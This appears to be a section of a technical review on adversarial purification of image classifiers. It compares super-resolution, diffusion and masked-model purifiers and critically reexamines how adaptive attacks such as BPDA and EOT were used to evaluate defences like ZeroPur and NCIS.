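In *Adversarial Purification via Super-Resolution and Diffusion*, Park, Park and colleagues use super-resolution before the diffusion step, without blurring the image first. Their method, PuriFlow, doubles the image's width and height with a super-resolution network, shrinks it back to its original size, and then adds and removes noise as DiffPure does. Together, the enlarging and shrinking act as a quick trained denoiser, because the network fills in detail it has learnt from clean photographs and the shrinking averages that detail.

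They chose this order after comparing features inside VGG-19, a standard classifier. Super-resolution brought the features in the early layers, which respond to edges and textures, closer to those of the clean image than diffusion did, but diffusion removed more of the attack overall. They also prove that the enlarged and shrunken image lies near the set of natural images, but they do so by assuming an ideal super-resolution network, and that assumption already contains most of the conclusion.

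These are their ImageNet results for a purifier-blind PGD attack at 4/255, with very light noise:

| Purifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super-resolution | 73.7% | 30.7% | 0.01 |
| Diffusion | 74.5% | 38.4% | 1.08 |
| Both | 74.0% | 49.9% | 1.09 |

Adding super-resolution to diffusion raised accuracy by 11.5 percentage points and added a hundredth of a second of processing time. With nine times as many noise steps, the combination reached 68.8% accuracy. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy was 52.9%, compared with 40.9% for DiffPure.

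The gain may not depend on super-resolution, however. Park and colleagues also replaced it with older denoisers, again with the heavier noise. Wavelet denoising, which suppresses the weak components in each frequency band, gave a robust accuracy of 68.6%, compared with 68.7% to 69.5% for the four super-resolution networks they tried. The networks' advantage was mainly in standard accuracy, which ranged from 71.7% to 73.3%, compared with 71.2% for wavelets. Total variation minimisation did much worse, at 57.0%. As in Dai and colleagues' tests, a diffusion model seems to benefit from almost any reasonable cleaning beforehand.

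Repeating the enlarging and shrinking did not replace diffusion. Over three rounds without diffusion, robust accuracy rose and then levelled off, while standard accuracy fell and the pixel values moved further from the original.

### Relations between patches

The reference for one part of an image can also be the rest of that image. Masked reconstruction models learn to predict hidden patches of a photograph from the visible ones, so they learn how patches relate to each other. For example, a dog's head usually comes with a dog's body. Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *AMRM-Pure* that adversarial noise distorts these relations and that such models are highly sensitive to it.

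That sensitivity makes a masked model a poor purifier if it simply reconstructs the image. When Lin and colleagues tried one on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 1.6%. AMRM-Pure instead uses the sensitivity as a signal. It purifies the image by optimising it directly, changing the input to preserve the relations between its patches. This approach resembles SOAP.

Dou and colleagues apply the idea to two models, a masked autoencoder and MaskDiT, which combines masking with diffusion. They report better results than earlier purifiers on several benchmarks. They also train the model further with a classification loss, so the full method, unlike a blur or a tensor fit, needs labelled images as well as a large pretrained network.

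Simple local filters are still used alongside these larger models. *SmoothShift* (November 2026) applies local smoothing to vision-language models, which process images and text together.

### What a generative model adds and what it costs

A blur or a tensor fit can only rearrange or discard what the attacked image contains, while a generative model can add detail based on what photographs usually look like. Given a blurred photo of a dog, for example, it can generate new fur texture without copying the texture the attacker altered. The classifier then receives a sharp image like those it was trained on.

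The new detail is a guess, and it can be wrong even when the original image is clean. In examples from Park and colleagues, diffusion alone changed a clean photograph of a bubble so much that the classifier labelled it an obelisk. It also altered the texture of a terrapin, which was then labelled a mud turtle. ZeroPur's purification radius rules out large changes to the pixels, but most of the generative methods have no such limit, and their guides only discourage large changes.

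Running time varies enormously. Dai and colleagues measured the following times per image:

| Purifier | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Blur alone | 0.00001 s | 0.003 s |
| Blur and super-resolution | 0.07 s | 1.1 s |
| DiffPure | 0.6 s | 13.3 s |
| Guided diffusion | 2.2 s | 62.8 s |
| MimicDiffusion | 2.6 s | 146.1 s |

MimicDiffusion is slow because each guided step needs a gradient through the diffusion network. At the measured rate, purifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take almost 85 days. TNP doesn't use a generative model, but it is also slow because it fits a new description to every image and enlarges small ones to 256 pixels across. It took 12.4 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 14.1 seconds per ImageNet image on different hardware.

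Most of these papers use a pretrained diffusion model, which makes it easy to overlook the work of training one. That works for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, where good models are freely available. A hospital that wanted to protect an X-ray classifier would need a diffusion model of X-rays, and would probably have to train it.

Lin and colleagues tested a mismatch between model and images by purifying CIFAR-100 images with a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10. Standard accuracy fell to 38.1%, from 81.9% without a purifier, and robust accuracy was 33.8%. The diffusion model was trained on only ten kinds of object and tended to redraw everything as one of them. TNP, which has no training data, reached 62.3% standard and 44.3% robust accuracy with the same type of classifier.

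## Attacks that take the purifier into account

An attacker who knows that a service blurs input images can treat the blur as part of the classifier. If the filter is fixed, the gradient through both is easy to compute.

### Attacking through a filter

Write h for the classifier and G for a Gaussian blur. The attacker wants to raise the loss ℓ(h(G(x)), y). By the chain rule, and ignoring the image's borders,

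gradient with respect to x = G applied to [the gradient of ℓ(h(z), y) at z = G(x)]

The attacker computes the usual gradient at the blurred image and then blurs the gradient. With the 3 by 3 kernel from the earlier example, this removes any checkerboard pattern from the gradient, so the attack uses none of its budget on a pattern that the filter would delete. Patterns that survive the filter stay in the gradient. Even if they are weak, PGD moves every colour value by a full step because it uses only the sign of the gradient. The attack therefore tends towards smooth perturbations without the attacker having to specify how smooth they should be.

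An attacker can also easily compute gradients through a median filter, because each output value is a copy of one input value and the gradient passes to that pixel. Athalye and colleagues observe that attackers can often defeat a smooth, differentiable preprocessor by computing gradients through the preprocessor and classifier together.

### Obfuscated gradients and BPDA

Other preprocessors give the attacker no usable gradient. Suppose a defence rounds colour values to 16 levels, spaced 17 steps apart. Values of 120 and 121 both become 119, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. This makes the defence look robust, even though an attacker with a budget of 8 can raise 120 to 128, which rounds to 136.

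Athalye and colleagues say that a defence has obfuscated gradients when its design hides the gradient in this way but the adversarial examples remain. They describe three causes. The defence may contain an operation with no usable gradient, such as rounding. It may make random choices, so that the gradient for one choice is wrong for the next. It may also run a network so many times in a row that the gradient vanishes or explodes.

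Their answer to the first cause is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real preprocessor P forwards, but when it computes the gradient it replaces P with a differentiable function that behaves similarly. A purifier's output looks much like its input, so the simplest replacement is the identity, which returns its input unchanged:

gradient of ℓ(h(P(x)), y) ≈ gradient of ℓ(h(z), y) at z = P(x)

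In the rounding example, BPDA keeps increasing the value from 120 until it crosses to the next level, even though the output doesn't change before then. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps.

If the defence is random, the attack averages the gradient over many random draws, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). When the purifier runs a long loop, the attacker can limit the search to images that the purifier would leave unchanged.

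Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 machine learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and their attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The attacks defeated the input transformations of Guo and colleagues, using BPDA on JPEG compression and rounding, EOT on random cropping, and both techniques on total variation minimisation and image quilting.

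PixelDefend, an early purifier, changes an image to make it more likely under a generative model. Its developers dismissed attacks on the whole system because of vanishing gradients and the amount of computation required. They reported 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of about 8/255. The BPDA attack reduced this to 9%.

Defense-GAN tries to return an image of a handwritten digit to the manifold of natural images by replacing it with the nearest image its generative network can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the images the network can produce. A perfect version of the purifier would leave these unchanged. The real purifier altered some of them, so the researchers switched to BPDA, which succeeded 45% of the time.

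### ZeroPur under BPDA

Liu and colleagues tested ZeroPur on CIFAR-10 with BPDA, using the identity in place of the purifier and a budget of 8/255. Each cell gives robust accuracy after 10 attack steps, then after 40.

| Classifier's training | ResNet-18 | WideResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 34.4% / 32.2% | 50.6% / 50.5% |
| Crops and flips | 39.9% / 39.5% | 34.2% / 34.4% |
| Strong augmentation | 70.7% / 70.4% | 68.8% / 68.5% |

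When trained with the usual crops and flips, both classifiers scored close to 69% against AutoAttack if it ignored the purifier. Their accuracy falls by 30 points or more when the attacker uses knowledge of ZeroPur in the crudest way. Classifiers trained with strong augmentation lose 13 or 14 points and still score about 70%.

Liu and colleagues call the results stable and the defence acceptable, though they concede in their conclusion that ZeroPur is less effective against strong adaptive attacks such as BPDA. The stability is weak evidence of robustness, because accuracy would level off after ten steps whether the attack had found the worst perturbations or had got stuck following a bad gradient. They report BPDA only at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Testing larger budgets would help to distinguish the two cases, because a working attack should bring accuracy to zero when the budget is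 large enough.

There is a specific reason to distrust the identity here. Adaptive Projection starts from the received image and takes 50 steps, each of which moves a colour value up or down by 0.2/255. The purified image is therefore

P(x) = x + c(x)

where c(x) is a sum of fixed-size steps. A tiny change to x almost never reverses any of these steps, so the derivative of c is zero nearly everywhere. Apart from values that hit black or white, the identity is then the exact derivative of ZeroPur. It is still a poor guide for an attacker, whose real changes are large enough to reverse many of the steps. As with rounding, the exact derivative contains no trace of those reversals. An attacker who carefully differentiated the published algorithm, sign functions included, would get the same gradient as Liu and colleagues and learn nothing more.

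### How much BPDA can miss

Results for other purifiers suggest how far BPDA can fall short. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, compared it with attacks that compute gradients through the purifier itself, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Purifier | BPDA | Gradients through the purifier |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.45% | 46.84% |
| Guided diffusion (Wang and colleagues) | 75.59% | 24.06% |
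| ADP | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| DISCO | 47.18% | 0.00% |

DISCO, a trained purifier that does not use diffusion, scored 47% under BPDA. This is higher than ZeroPur's score with ordinary training, but it did not reflect any real robustness.

The drops for these four purifiers range from 33 to 52 points. The purifiers work differently from ZeroPur, so such a figure can't simply be subtracted from ZeroPur's score, but 34%, 40% and 70% are clearly upper bounds. The table also casts doubt on Liu and colleagues' explanation that ZeroPur is weak because it has no external model, since all four of these purifiers have one.

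The BPDA column allows a fairer comparison between ZeroPur and DiffPure than the purifier-blind results did, because Lee and Kim also used a WideResNet with ordinary training. Under BPDA, DiffPure keeps 81% accuracy and ZeroPur 34%, whereas the two were within about two points of each other in the headline comparison. The attacks differ in their other settings, but hardly enough to explain a 47-point gap.

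Diffusion purifiers were hard to attack this way at first because computing a gradient through dozens of denoising steps takes a lot of memory to store the network's activations for every step. The DiffPure paper avoided this with the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backwards, but the gradient's accuracy depends on the numerical solver. Lee and Kim instead computed gradients through a shortened purifier that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps. With PGD and EOT, this attack lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy to 46.84%, compared with 74.38% under the adjoint method.

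Later work supports the lower figure. *ADBM* (2024) gets 45.83% when it computes the full gradient, compared with 51.13% when it follows Lee and Kim's practice. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) also treats DiffPure's original 70.64%, the number in ZeroPur's comparison table, as an overestimate.

### The defence-aware test

Liu and colleagues also designed an attack specifically against Guided Shift. They reason that an attacker has two goals. The image must fool the classifier, and its embedding must match that of its own blurred copy, so that the copy no longer offers a direction for the correction. The attack adds the two:

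maximise ℓ(g(f(x′)), y) + λ · s(f(x′), f(blur(x′)))

Here x′ is the attacked image, s is cosine similarity, and λ sets the weight of the second goal. The attack used 40 steps of PGD at 8/255, with values of λ from 0 to 10,000.

The attack ignores the purifier when λ = 0. As λ rose, ZeroPur's advantage over an undefended classifier shrank, but the attack also fooled the undefended classifier less often, and it was most effective overall at λ = 0. Liu and colleagues conclude that fooling the classifier and defeating the purifier are conflicting goals, and that accounting for the defence is not worthwhile for an attacker.

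The paper's own BPDA results contradict this. BPDA does account for the defence, and it cuts robust accuracy by 30 percentage points. The failure must lie in the formula, which would fail for several reasons.

The first term measures the classifier's error on the image before purification. An attacker doesn't need that error, because the service classifies only the purified image. An attack that leaves the image correctly classified before purification but misclassified afterward is a complete success, yet this formula would score it as a failure. The attacker therefore loses nothing when the success rate against the undefended classifier falls.

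The attack can satisfy the second term without fooling the classifier. Many clean images already have embeddings close to those of their blurred copies, so a large λ pushes the attack towards smooth images that are easy to recognise. The formula doesn't require the blurred copy to be misclassified. Replacing the second term with the loss on the blurred copy, ℓ(g(f(blur(x′))), y), would prevent this. The two terms would then reinforce each other, because a smooth perturbation can fool the classifier on both x′ and its blurred copy.

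The attacker also doesn't need a perfect match. In the two-dimensional example, the attacked image has the embedding (0, 1) and the dog region begins at 45 degrees. Suppose the attacker brings the blurred copy's embedding to (0.2, 0.98). The direction from the attacked image to the copy still leads towards the dog region, but moving twice the distance to the copy only reaches (0.4, 0.96), which is still classified as a cat. ZeroPur would have to move more than four and a half times the distance to the copy to change the label.

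Croce and colleagues tested a defence that adds corrections to a network's internal activations. Its developers had made the same kind of argument, saying that an adaptive attack was infeasible because it would have to force those corrections to zero. Croce and colleagues showed that the defence could fail even with the corrections in place. At a budget of 2/255, accuracy was 34.5% under an attack on the classifier alone and 5.6% under an adaptive attack.

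The AID-Purifier paper had also tested a two-goal attack that combined the classification loss with the score of the network that detects attacks. It did no better than an attack that ignored the purifier. An ordinary attack on the whole system then succeeded. Croce and colleagues recommend treating such a result as a warning. An attacker can always fall back on the attack that ignores the purifier, so an adaptive attack that does worse is badly built.

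One failed attack cannot show that a defence works. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one successful method, so a defender has to show that no attack succeeds.

### What an attack on all of ZeroPur would involve

A proper test would maximise the loss on the purified image, with the whole of ZeroPur as the purifier. That means covering:

1. The random noise at the start. The attack has to average its gradient over several draws, or fix the random seed during a check.
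2. All ten rounds of Guided Shift, including the new blurred copy in each round.
3. All 50 steps of Adaptive Projection, whose direction depends on where Guided Shift ended.
4. The sign function in each of those 60 steps. The attack can keep it in the forward pass and put a smooth curve in its place when computing gradients.
5. The gradient of a gradient, since every step of the purifier already follows one.

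The computing time is manageable. Lee and Kim typically used 512 images, 200 attack steps and 20 random draws per step, or about two million purifications. At ZeroPur's measured speed with a ResNet-18, these would take about 19 hours on one graphics card. The extra gradient computations might extend that to several days.

Some approximations take less computation. To break SOAP, the purifier most like Guided Shift, Croce and colleagues averaged the classifier's gradients over all the intermediate images, which pushes the whole path towards a wrong label. Against another purifier that takes 20 steps, they prepared the attack on a five-step version and then tested it on the full one. Both methods could also be used against ZeroPur. Croce and colleagues also advise running attacks that use no gradients, because these do not depend on how well the purifier has been approximated.

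### NCIS when the attacker sees the purifier

Cha and colleagues ran BPDA against their own methods on 5,000 ImageNet images, using ten steps of PGD at 16/255. For this test, they added fresh random noise, typically about 13/255 in size, to every input before purifying it.

| Purifier | Standard | PGD without the purifier | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated smoothing | 63.06% | 44.46% | 7.90% |
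| NCIS, four passes | 66.58% | 45.64% | 24.56% |
| NCIS, five passes | 61.20% | 48.42% | 33.20% |
| NRP, small version | 66.56% | 37.30% | 33.52% |

The attack reduces the robust accuracy of repeated smoothing by more than four fifths, even with the added noise and only ten steps. It did not need BPDA, because the gradient of a Gaussian filter can be computed exactly.

NCIS resists these attacks better, and Cha and colleagues conclude that it can withstand purifier-aware attacks too. Their evidence is weak. NCIS is also differentiable, so they could have attacked it directly instead of using BPDA's approximation, and they do not mention averaging over the random noise. The increase from 24.6% to 33.2% with a single extra pass may also come partly from a weaker attack, because BPDA's approximation gets worse with every pass.

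Even attacks that use exact gradients might not show whether a purifier is robust. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes classifiers that, like NCIS, have a trained convolutional front end. Every part of these classifiers is differentiable, yet the front end masks the gradient so strongly that standard gradient attacks fail.

### Independent re-evaluations

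Croce and colleagues tested nine defences that optimise something for each image. Besides SOAP, AID-Purifier and the confidence-raising method described earlier, they included these, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Defence | Reported | Re-evaluated | Classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| HD | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Mao and colleagues' purifier | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
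| SODEF | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |

HD changes an image to make the classifier less sure of every class. SODEF adds a layer designed to settle into stable states after the network's feature extractor, without changing the image. Three of the four defenses build on an adversarially trained network and end up slightly weaker than that network alone. The exception, ADP, raises an ordinary classifier's accuracy under attack from zero to a third, though adversarial training does better. ADP's developers had relied on BPDA, but ADP consists of plain forward passes, so Croce and colleagues could compute its gradients directly and average them over 200 noise draws at each attack step.

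None of the nine significantly improved on a fixed network, and classification took between 2 and 518 times as long. SOAP was the slowest.

A more recent defence, Ensemble Everything Everywhere, adds noise to reduced copies of the image at several resolutions and combines the network's intermediate results from all of them into one answer. Its designers hoped that a perturbation could not fool the network at every scale. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that the randomness and the method of combining results severely mask the gradient. Using standard adaptive techniques with perturbations of up to 8/255, they lowered the defence's robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100.

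An earlier version of that evaluation contained a bug that made the perturbations ten times larger than the defence allows. The figures above come from the corrected version, which also includes results from a second team.

### Cost, randomness and secrecy

Defenders have replied that strong attacks require too much computation. This argument is somewhat persuasive when an attacker must fool a system thousands of times a day. But an attacker can often spend a long time preparing a single image, while the defender has to purify every image that arrives. Athalye and colleagues reject any limit on the attacker's computing power, arguing that a defence is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one.

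Other defences rely on randomness. *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (2020) first confirms that fixed transformations are weak. After 50 rounds of BPDA, total variation minimisation, JPEG compression and rounding all left accuracy below 5%. The paper then proposes distorting the image at random, so that the output differs substantially from the input and the identity function is a poor approximation of the transformation.

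Randomness does stop BPDA with the identity, but EOT was designed for randomised defences. One earlier defence resized and padded each image at random, and its developers thought an attack over all the random choices was computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to average over a sample of the choices and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%. Randomness still makes testing harder and the choice of attack more important. Lee and Kim found AutoAttack weaker than PGD with EOT against diffusion purifiers, while *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* reports that AutoAttack was very effective against ensembles that pick a network at random.

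Against these attacks, repeated smoothing and NCIS depend most on keeping the purifier secret. Cha and colleagues assume that outsiders cannot access the purifier, but the earlier sections described how queries can reveal it. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, from July 2026, considers an attacker who has the classifier and a public diffusion purifier but no access to the purifier in use, not even through queries.

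The PGDTransfer attack is plain PGD with EOT, computed through the public purifier. The evaluators then passed the adversarial images through eight other purifiers, including an averaging filter, a Gaussian filter with added noise, JPEG compression, DiffPure and MimicDiffusion. At a perturbation limit of 4/255, the attack succeeded 80.4% of the time on average across the filters, compression and diffusion purifiers, counting only images that every system had classified correctly before the attack.

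A perturbation that survives one good purifier evidently tends to survive others, although attacks prepared on weak purifiers transferred poorly to diffusion ones. Such transfer also undermines defences that switch at random between purifiers, because one image can defeat all of them. ZeroPur was not among the purifiers considered, and the attacker knew the classifier, so an attacker who has to guess both the purifier and the classifier would do worse. But ZeroPur's main appeal is that it protects ready-made classifiers, many of which anyone can download, so an attacker may not have to guess the classifier.

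### Changes that are not additive noise

Everything so far assumes that the attacker adds a small number to each colour value. Attackers can also blur an image, cover part of it or bend it. Nan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NAPPure*, study these three changes:

- The blur attack chooses the weights of a 5 by 5 filter. Each weight starts at 0.04 and may move by up to 0.025 either way.
- The patch attack fills a square of 7 by 7 pixels in the centre of the image with any pattern.
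- The distortion attack shifts each pixel by a small distance, and smooths the shifts so that the result looks natural.

A smoothed reference should do badly against attacks that blur the image, displace its outlines or add a patch. If the attacker has already blurred the image, a smoothed copy is blurrier still, and moving towards it takes the image further from the clean one. Blurring also cannot move displaced outlines back. A 3 by 3 filter cannot bring colour from outside a 7 by 7 patch into its middle. ZeroPur's purification radius is a further limit, because a patch can change a colour value by 200 levels and the purifier can reverse only 10 of them. Liu and colleagues tested only additive perturbations.

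NAPPure tries to work out what the attacker did. Let T(x, v) be the image that results from applying a change with settings v to a clean image x, where v might be the weights of the blur. Given the received image x′, the method looks for the most likely pair of x and v:

maximise over x and v: log p(x) + log p(v) + log p(x′ | x, v)

The first term favours images that are likely under a diffusion model, and the second favours mild changes. The third requires that applying the change v to the proposed clean image x reproduces the received image. NAPPure adjusts x and v in turn, usually for 500 steps, and passes the final x to the classifier. If the change is additive and every v is equally likely, the last two terms drop out, leaving only the search for a likely image, which some ordinary purifiers already perform.

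These are the robust accuracies on GTSRB, a set of photographs of 43 kinds of traffic sign:

| Defence | Blur | Patch | Distortion | Additive, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4% | 13.7% | 1.6% | 3.1% |
| DiffPure | 61.5% | 46.3% | 21.9% | 60.7% |
| NAPPure, type known | 86.9% | 74.2% | 51.4% | 83.2% |
| NAPPure, type unknown | 76.2% | 57.2% | 37.4% | 66.4% |

DiffPure is effective against additive noise but adds only four points against the blur attack. NAPPure does much better when given the kind of change to undo. The version in the last row allows for all four kinds at once and loses between 11 and 17 points. Both versions need a formula or a trained model for each kind of change, so neither covers an attacker who invents a new kind.

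The gain against blur almost disappears on larger images. With a 15 by 15 blur on ImageNet, NAPPure scored 21.5% and DiffPure 20.8%. NAPPure still led against distortion, 21.5% to 7.8%.

All of these scores may be too high. Nan and colleagues say their attack has full access to each defence, but they report a score of 79.1% for DiffPure against additive noise on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, while Lee and Kim measured 46.8% at the same perturbation limit. Nan and colleagues used a newer diffusion model in DiffPure, which could explain some of the gap, but a weak attack on the purifier is a simpler explanation. NAPPure's 500 steps are even harder to differentiate through, so its scores call for at least as much caution.
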